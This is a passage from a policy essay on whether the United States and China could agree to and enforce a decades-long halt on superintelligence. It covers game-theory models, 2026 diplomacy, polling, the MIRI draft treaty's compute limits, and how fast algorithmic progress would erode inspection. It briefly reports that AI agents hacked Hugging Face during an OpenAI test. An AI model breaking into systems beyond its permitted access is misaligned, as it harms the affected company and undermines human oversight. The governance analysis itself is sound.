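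Brain emulation could avoid both limits. Scientists would copy the structure of a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thought and felt as the person did. Copies could run faster than people, and there could be thousands of them. But the technology is a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. A wiring map also leaves out much of what a working copy would need.

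Carlsmith thinks brain emulation would take quite a while if only humans worked on it, but fewer than 500 people now work on it directly, so a large increase in effort could speed it up a lot. Advanced AI could help too. Carlsmith still expects AIs that are capable alignment researchers to arrive sooner, because emulation depends on slow biological experiments.

The enhanced researchers would probably still have to experiment on real AI systems. Somebody would need to decide which experiments were safe and when a system was ready to launch, as they would today. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, just as better engineers need fewer prototypes. That is plausible, and it is the main attraction of the plan if people have only one chance to get it right.

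But everyone else, including officials who could not follow the theory, would have to rely on a small group of enhanced people far more intelligent than themselves, and Carlsmith warns that some of those people might seek power. The problem would be milder than with AI, because enhanced people would grow up with families and ordinary human attachments, and a mistake in raising one of them would be much less likely to kill everyone.

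### What a ban on AI research would leave

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general AI more capable, as well as training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval and could use only approved methods.

| Route to safer AI | What could continue | What the ban would stop or hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Most of it | Work that also reveals how to build more capable AI |
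| Interpretability | Study of existing models | Study of larger models, and perhaps findings that would help improve them |
| AI systems as alignment researchers | Research by existing models, and small experiments | More capable AI researchers, and many new training methods |
| Bostrom's burst | Nothing until the halt ended | The AGI that researchers would need to study |
| Human enhancement | Embryo selection and gene editing | Possibly brain emulation, if governments counted it as AI research |
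| Better institutions | All of it | Nothing |

The limits on compute would leave room for much automated alignment research. Each training run in the experiment by Wen and colleagues took less than two hours. Even on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of that length would use under 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which developers would need approval.

The limits on research would be a bigger obstacle. The methods Claude found help a strong model perform better with poor teaching, and an official could reasonably call that research into more capable AI. Many alignment methods have this problem, because a model that does what people want is usually more useful. Strict rules could stop much of the work that the halt was supposed to make time for, while loose rules would let companies relabel ordinary development as safety research.

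Carlsmith would accept more of the second risk. He thinks the main purpose of restraint is to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI, and that a halt that forbids this may end before theory or human enhancement has produced much. Scher and colleagues would rather give up the extra progress than let anyone build the systems it requires. Their position makes most sense if a halt can last for decades and researchers can achieve a lot through theory, while Carlsmith's makes more sense if a halt is likely to break down after a few years.

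Governments could try to get both kinds of progress by spending the long halt on theory and institutions and then building AGI in a single project under international inspection. Researchers would start with a better understanding and could still benefit from Bostrom's burst. But the governments would have to be willing to pause again once AGI was running, when much of the world would be impatient for its benefits.

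## Whether countries would agree to a long halt

A long halt would fail if either the United States or China kept going, so both governments would have to prefer it to racing. Many people think they never will. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the *Statement on Superintelligence* by warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true if the United States stops alone, but it doesn't follow that both countries would lose by stopping together.

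### Prisoners and stag hunters

People who expect a race are often thinking of the prisoner's dilemma. In it, police question two suspects separately, and each will get a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does. So they betray each other, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if they expect the other to help, and a hare if they don't. Cooperation can last without outside enforcement, but only as long as the hunters trust each other.

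Carlsmith argues that AI could resemble a stag hunt. In the example, a country sees a 50% risk of extinction if it races alone and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Its choice also depends on how much it would dislike a world led by its rival. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives 100 points to a world it leads, 50 to one its rival leads, 75 to one that neither dominates, and none to extinction. If both race, suppose each is equally likely to win. The country can then expect these scores:

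| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 67.5 | 20 |
| Country races | 50 | 35 |

The country does better by holding back if its rival does, because winning the race isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk, but it should race if the rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both countries holding back and both racing are stable outcomes.

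With these scores, the country should hold back if it sees at least a 46% chance that its rival will too. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the country thinks a world led by its rival would be less than a ninth as good as one it led itself. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well think that. But if two hurried projects together carried an extinction risk above about 73%, the country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

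Carlsmith warns that pessimism about the other side can be self-fulfilling. If American leaders assume that China will race, they will race too, and China will then have good reason to do the same.

### When one side doubts the danger

This changes if one government thinks superintelligence is safe. Suppose it sees no risk of extinction and expects a 70% chance of winning. By the same scoring, it expects 85 points from a race and 75 from mutual restraint. It would race whatever the other country did, and would refuse an agreement even if it trusted the other country completely. The other country, which sees the danger, would then have to choose between racing and letting its rival build superintelligence alone. With these numbers it should race, even though it believes racing will probably end in extinction.

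A government that doubts the danger might still accept restraint in exchange for benefits such as lower tariffs or access to technology. In this example, it would need compensation worth only ten points. But a long halt would require the other side to keep providing these benefits for decades, and each new government could demand more. Persuading doubtful governments that the danger is real would be more reliable, if that were possible.

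### A model of self-interested restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to show that countries could choose a halt for selfish reasons. It models two countries that each choose once whether to race or pause. Both countries face a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1 point, and a safe loss is worth less, depending on how much the winner gains at the loser's expense. Each country loses C points in a catastrophe.

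Racing against a rival that has paused makes a country more likely to win. If the countries are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. It will therefore join a pause only if it fears catastrophe enough to give up that advantage. The general condition for keeping to a mutual pause is

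C ≥ (W/r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, r is the 15% risk from racing, σ measures the technological uncertainty, and q is the chance that the rival wins if both pause. A second formula gives the point at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. Together they give these results for evenly matched countries:

| Assumptions | Both race | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause regardless |
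|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, little uncertainty | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, losing has a value of zero, so a government that considered extinction no worse than losing to its rival would have a C of zero and would race. To keep to a pause, it would have to consider the gap between losing and extinction at least 1.6 times as large as the gap between winning and losing. That condition seems easy to meet, since extinction would kill the government's own citizens, but many people during the Cold War said they would rather die than live under their enemies.

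The middle column is a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues also describe "Subversion", in which the leading country is willing to pause but the weaker one sees a chance to overtake it. If the leader would win 90% of the time after a mutual pause, the weaker country keeps to the pause only if C is at least 3.7. The leader could lower that figure to about 1.3 by credibly promising that the loser would get half as much as the winner. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a ten-year wait, goes further by keeping American and Chinese AI at the same level, which would give China much more reason to join.

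The model is much less useful for judging a halt of decades. It doesn't account for time, so it leaves out the delay caused by a pause and the deaths that would occur while waiting. It also assumes that both countries can still obtain superintelligence after pausing, and that whoever wins does so with no risk. That is closer to careful development than to a generation without superintelligence. However, if a pause still left a 5% risk, the threshold would rise only from 1.6 to about 2, so the assumption of perfect safety matters less than one might expect.

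Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. More competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain. Countries may disagree about the danger, and the loser of a race might go on to build its own superintelligence. The binary choice also leaves out continuing development while spending more on safety, which many governments would probably prefer.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in 2023, the safety institutes founded afterwards, and President Biden's executive order on AI. They don't mention that Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They may be right about the trend in public concern, but the American government's policy moved the other way. Two of the paper's authors, including Aguirre, also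 work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition the paper defends. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the choice of evidence carefully.

### Agreements that outlive governments

A twenty-year halt that began in 2027 would span five American presidential elections. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew, the halt would have a 41% chance of ending early, and a century-long halt would have a 93% chance. Even a 3% chance at each election would add up to 14% over twenty years and 53% over a century. China has no competitive elections, but its policy could also change abruptly under a new leader.

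Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational actor, but they recognise that American politicians compete every four years. A president would bear the economic cost of a halt immediately, while most of the safety benefits might come under a successor. An opponent could promise voters faster growth and new medicines from ending the halt. Renewing it could therefore be bad for the president even if it served the country's long-term interests.

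Repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate. A country that cheats on a trade agreement can expect years of retaliation, which may be enough to deter cheating. The threat is weaker for a halt on advanced AI, because a country that built superintelligence first might never have to face retaliation. It works only if building superintelligence takes long enough for the other side to notice and respond.

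A halt may also become harder to maintain in its later decades. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a more realistic model, countries would pause until another year of safety work was worth less to them than getting ahead of their rival. If launch risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, the twentieth year of waiting would reduce it by less than one percentage point, so a country might see little reason to keep waiting while its rival prepared to resume. But if the countries used what researchers had learned, a collapse then would be much less dangerous than an early one, because launch risk would have fallen to about 6%.

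Some agreements last for decades. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases off the continent since 1961, under twelve American presidents. But nobody expected Antarctica to decide who would dominate the world, so the treaty's members gave up little by keeping it. The best comparison for superintelligence would be a technology that a government badly wanted and gave up for generations because a rival did too, but examples are hard to find.

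A country could also slow down without an agreement if it was far enough ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". It requires no trust and could provide valuable time, but a country with a one-year lead can wait only about a year before its rival catches up. A delay of decades would require getting the rival to stop, whether by persuasion, payment or force. Using force would be dangerous too, since a war between the United States and China could itself be an existential catastrophe.

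Changes of government can also make a halt more likely. A president who dismisses the danger may have a successor who takes it seriously, and Carlsmith expects political attitudes to shift as AI affects more people's lives. The Second World War shows how much countries can do once they accept that a threat is real. The Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. However, they kept up that effort for about six years, against an obvious enemy. A long halt would take less effort each year, but countries would have to keep it up for decades or longer.

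### Washington and Beijing in 2026

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, while Trump was publicly rejecting the kind of guardrails under discussion. On the day he met Xi Jinping at the White House in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, however, publicly urged safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

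At the summit, the United States and China agreed to keep talking. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't mean that the two countries have begun negotiating over superintelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

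The governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, which some people have compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz notes that it's unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

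Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulation intended to suppress AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports both remarks and adds that the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier.

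The most specific result concerned military AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even a strict version would leave both countries free to build superintelligence, as long as a person approved its military decisions.

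These talks could still matter for a future halt. Countries in a stag hunt need evidence that their rival will cooperate, and officials who have handled an AI accident together might find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement. But better communication cannot produce a halt that neither side wants. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Xi's call for human control is compatible with building more capable AI as fast as China can.

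No government appears to have endorsed a delay of decades.

### Calls at the United Nations

Smaller countries have been more willing to support international controls. In the week of the Washington summit, 22 of them, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Aguirre welcomed these appeals but wanted immediate action, and notes that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

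Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council the next day. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would help governments detect dangerous systems, and a treaty for a long halt would probably need something similar. But the companies could accept all of them and keep building. The term "pacing" likewise suggests a slower advance, and it doesn't specify whether superintelligence should come in five years or fifty.

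The Security Council could in theory impose binding rules on every country. But the United States and China can each veto them, so any rule would need the consent of the two governments it would restrain most.

### Prospects for the Sanders-Casar bill

The most ambitious proposal in Washington is the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence, which its sponsors unveiled in September. Cappelletti wrote at the time that it "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress because lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

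The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Unless he changes his mind, the ban has little chance of becoming law before the next president takes office in 2029.

Its influence on that election could be greater. Cappelletti reports that possible presidential candidates have been hurrying to publish AI policies. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. These measures are far milder than a ban, but a few years ago few presidential candidates would have needed a policy on advanced AI.

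An American ban would also have to account for China. In the example with 50% and 60% risks, the country got its worst score by holding back alone. Sanders and Casar would therefore commit the United States to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls against superintelligence projects elsewhere. Passing the ban first might convince China either that America was serious or that China could now win.

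Sanders compares the task to the arms control talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is encouraging because the two leaders reached a treaty even though they distrusted each other's governments. But they had first agreed about the danger, jointly declaring in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi have made no comparable statement about a race to superintelligence, and they would probably have to make one before any serious negotiation over a long halt.

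### What the public has been willing to support

Surveys from 2025 show wide support for caution, but the results depend on what people were choosing between.

| Survey | Respondents | Position and support |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,100 American adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly: 80% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | About 2,300 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans: 60% |
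| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable: 64% |

Gallup asked whether people would accept the drawbacks of having rules. Somebody could agree with the 80% and still want superintelligence within a few years, as long as companies took reasonable precautions. The British question is much closer to a ban, but people could support it without deciding whether the ban should ever end. Those who supported the Future of Life Institute's position might expect researchers to prove superintelligence safe in three years or in a hundred. Two of the three polls were done for organisations that campaign against building superintelligence, which is a reason to look for similar results from other pollsters.

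Roussel and colleagues say that a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the institute's 64%, but that poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. This is good evidence of worry, but someone can worry about AI and still oppose a halt, for example because they worry even more about China. In a YouGov poll from the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Concern about AI can also have little to do with superintelligence. In a 2026 poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier.

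The only pause length specified in these results is the six months that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, which about 60% of Americans supported. Most people would lose almost nothing by waiting six months. With a fifty-year halt, the same voters would give up any benefits of superintelligence they might have lived to see. Their support for a short pause, or for waiting until superintelligence is safe, doesn't show how many would accept such a long halt. Pollsters could find out by giving different groups the same description of the risks and benefits, offering each group a wait of five, twenty or fifty years, and comparing the answers.

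## Whether a halt could be enforced for decades

Even a halt that both governments wanted would fail if one of them secretly built superintelligence, or if somebody else did. The most detailed plan for preventing this is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but they are less sure about the long run and concede that making it last as long as necessary "may not be practical".

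### What the draft would control

The plan relies mainly on AI chips, which are expensive and specialised. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. The plan measures clusters of chips against the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
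| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a declared site under inspection |
| Making and selling AI chips | Tracking from the factory onwards, and normally no sales to countries outside the agreement |
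| Research into more capable general AI, cheaper training or better AI chips | Ban or close monitoring |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A person with a legal, uninspected cluster could therefore train small models but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

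Countries would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors.

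Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. They could measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running it does, so slow cables would allow ChatGPT to answer questions but prevent anyone from training its successor.

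Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or refused to join. If those failed, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. Such threats might deter a small country but are much less credible against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

Another weakness of the draft is that either of those two countries could veto an inspection of its own territory, because inspecting a suspicious site would require the Executive Council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention, blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the council. The veto is strange in an agreement between governments that expect each other to cheat, although spies and whistleblowers could partly make up for blocked inspections.

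### The limits and the models of late 2026

xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Training each one takes at least a hundred times as much compute as the draft would allow for a new model. The draft would leave existing models in service, so for years the best AI in use would be far larger than anything developers could legally train.

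Existing hardware exceeds the limits by an even wider margin. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, nearly 94,000 times the cluster limit. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eleven minutes. In practice it would take longer, but other countries would still have little time to react if a government expelled the inspectors.

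Inspectors would also have to deal with many owners of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025.

Fixed limits go out of date quickly. Under the European Union's AI Act, extra rules apply to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that this figure reflected the technology of 2023, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. The MIRI draft handles this better because the head of its technical body could immediately tighten a limit for thirty days, though keeping it tighter after that would require the agreement of both the United States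 and China.

One of the draft's assumptions is already out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on preventing new training. By October 2026 METR was attributing most of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models were being used for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder. Anybody can download open-weight models and run them privately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best of these are only six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

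### Why each year makes enforcement harder

A halt that could work for three years might be impossible to keep up for thirty, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year. Ten years of unchecked progress at that rate would cut it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train today. After those ten years, it would take about 1.7 × 10²². A legal cluster of 16 H100s, which would not be subject to inspection, could do that in twelve days.

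This would make inspectors' work harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who could probably have found the larger cluster might well miss the smaller one.

Carlsmith uses nearly the same rate, a halving every eight months, to estimate how long a secret project would take to catch up with a leader who had paused. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a little over three halvings, or just over two years. One with a hundredth needs between six and seven, or about four and a half years.

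Catching up here means reaching the level at which the leader stopped. If that level is well short of superintelligence, the secret project will still have further to go after it catches up, which gives the other countries longer to find it. This is a good reason to start a halt early. It also means Carlsmith's figures are not a forecast of when a halt would end in disaster.

### How fast methods are improving

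Recent estimates of the rate vary widely, but most are higher than threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a rough best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three lower estimates, with halving times of six to eight months (about threefold to fourfold a year).

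The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. A reader of the LessWrong version thought that was too high but agreed that threefold a year was too low.

One reason for the disagreement is that companies rarely publish how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measured how much more capable models became for a fixed amount of training compute, and its yearly estimates differed by a factor of sixteen.

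Another reason is that some of the progress comes from copying existing models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation would help a secret project catch up with existing models, which would still be in service during a halt. It would do much less to help the project surpass them, because there would be no better model to copy. The highest estimates therefore probably exaggerate how quickly a secret project could approach superintelligence.

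### How far a halt would slow this down

None of these rates describes a world where governments had capped training and banned much of the research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that progress would slow sharply. Earlier research had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested.

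They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to about 10²² operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, most of the gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

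If this is right, much of the apparent steady stream of inventions came from using a few good ideas with more and more compute. A cap on compute would end that source of progress. It would also make new ideas harder to discover, because a method that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, half the rate that Scher and colleagues fear.

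The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The experiments used tiny models, and Epoch AI says that applying the results to large ones means "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. Better training data also explains a good deal of recent progress, and it might keep improving under a cap, as might any research that AI systems could do in secret.

How long a halt could last depends heavily on the rate. The table extends Carlsmith's calculation to other rates and also shows how long it would take before a training run that needs 10²⁷ operations today could be done in a year on 16 H100s.

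| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's compute | Catch-up time with 1% | Time until the run fits on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 2-fold | 3 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6 years | 11 years | 19 years |
| 1.3-fold | 9 years | 18 years | 29 years |

These figures hold only if chips stop improving. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, which is why the draft would also ban research into better AI chips. On the other hand, AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless its owners found replacements.

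Given these numbers, a twenty-year halt looks enforceable only if governments hold progress to about 1.5-fold a year or less. Limiting chips alone would not be enough if methods kept improving threefold a year.

Carlsmith similarly thinks a large coalition could probably be confident that nobody would build a world-ending system "at least for a few years", and perhaps for much longer, especially if it tightened its limits over time. But he considers the difficulty of restricting research a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a pause of decades.

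### Could governments stop the research?

Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do the relevant work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and note a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would stop much of the work without any spying.

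This is fairly convincing for a single country enforcing its own law, and Carlsmith agrees that such a ban would be a strong deterrent. But the American and Chinese governments would also each have to know that the other was not running a secret state project, and researchers with ordinary computers are far harder to detect than a data centre. If each government suspected the other of continuing, each would have a reason to continue in secret, and they would keep racing on research even though both had stopped building larger models.

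A small group could also be enough to undermine a halt. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A halt might survive steady improvement that inspectors could anticipate, but fail after one surprise of that size. As AI takes over more of the work, a secret project will need fewer people.

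Expertise can fade over decades. In the 2000s, American engineers struggled to remake Fogbank, a classified material in nuclear warheads, because few records and few of the original staff remained. The unwritten skills of training very large models might fade in the same way. But researchers have published much of what they know about AI, and a new generation could learn it from existing models.

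### Bombs, germs and babies

Governments have previously restrained dangerous technologies for decades, with mixed results. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

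That is a good record for arms control, but it would be disastrous for superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a single violation anywhere could kill everyone. The nuclear treaty also had the advantage that a bomb needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, and no new idea has made that amount fall threefold a year. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI. People learn from far less data than today's models need, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

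The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect.

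Pasechnik's defection supports the plan to protect whistleblowers, but a fourteen-year delay might be far too long in the case of AI. The draft would be much stricter about facilities and equipment than the biological treaty. Its rules on research would face a problem closer to that treaty's, since a secret programme could look like ordinary work from outside.

Limits on editing human embryos are the closest parallel to a ban on research that small teams can do. A 1997 Council of Europe convention prohibits genetic changes that children would inherit. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none that expressly allowed them. Most scientists have complied, but He Jiankui's experiment with edited embryos became public only after the babies had been born.

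His prison sentence may have discouraged others, but it could not undo what he had done. The restraint has also been fairly easy to maintain. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by screening embryos, so few people have a strong reason to break the rules. A company or government that expected superintelligence to bring it vast wealth or military power would have a much stronger reason to break a halt.

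The supply chain for advanced chips is narrower than any that earlier treaties could rely on, which makes AI easier to control in that respect. This advantage would matter most in the early years, while dangerous training still required a great many chips.

### Surveillance that would have to grow

If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit of 16 H100s to keep the same capability out of reach. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. In about four years it would fall to roughly a fifth of an H100, the computing power of one high-end gaming card. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the limit would take eleven years to fall that far.

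Scher and colleagues propose restricting research so that home computers never become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could. Under their proposal, a government would watch some thousands of researchers instead of hundreds of millions of computer owners.

That is clearly less intrusive, but the number of people to watch could grow. The leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft would also forbid members to allow the teaching or publication of prohibited research, which over several decades would limit what universities could teach students who have not yet been born. Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research everywhere would be "extremely scary in itself", much more so than inspecting chips.

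The precedents for controlling knowledge are weaker than those for controlling equipment. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. Scher and colleagues also cite the export rules the United States used to restrict cryptography until 1996. Strong encryption spread anyway, and billions of people now use it on their phones.

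### Who would hold the power

An agreement strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would give great power to whoever ran it. Under the draft agreement, countries that had not joined could not normally buy AI chips, and members could attack them for trying to build superintelligence. The draft forbids members from using such attacks to seize territory or change a regime. But the Executive Council would judge whether an attack was proper, and the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

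Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is less worrying because the regulator does not have to own the technology. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. That separation is harder to preserve between rival countries. To approve an American company's next model, an international body would have to study the company's methods, and American officials would assume that Chinese staff might pass those methods to a secret project in China. The rivals could avoid this risk by sharing everything in a single project, but then a few people would control the most powerful AI in the world.

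Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement. But they argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because a handful of people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared control would make abuse less likely.

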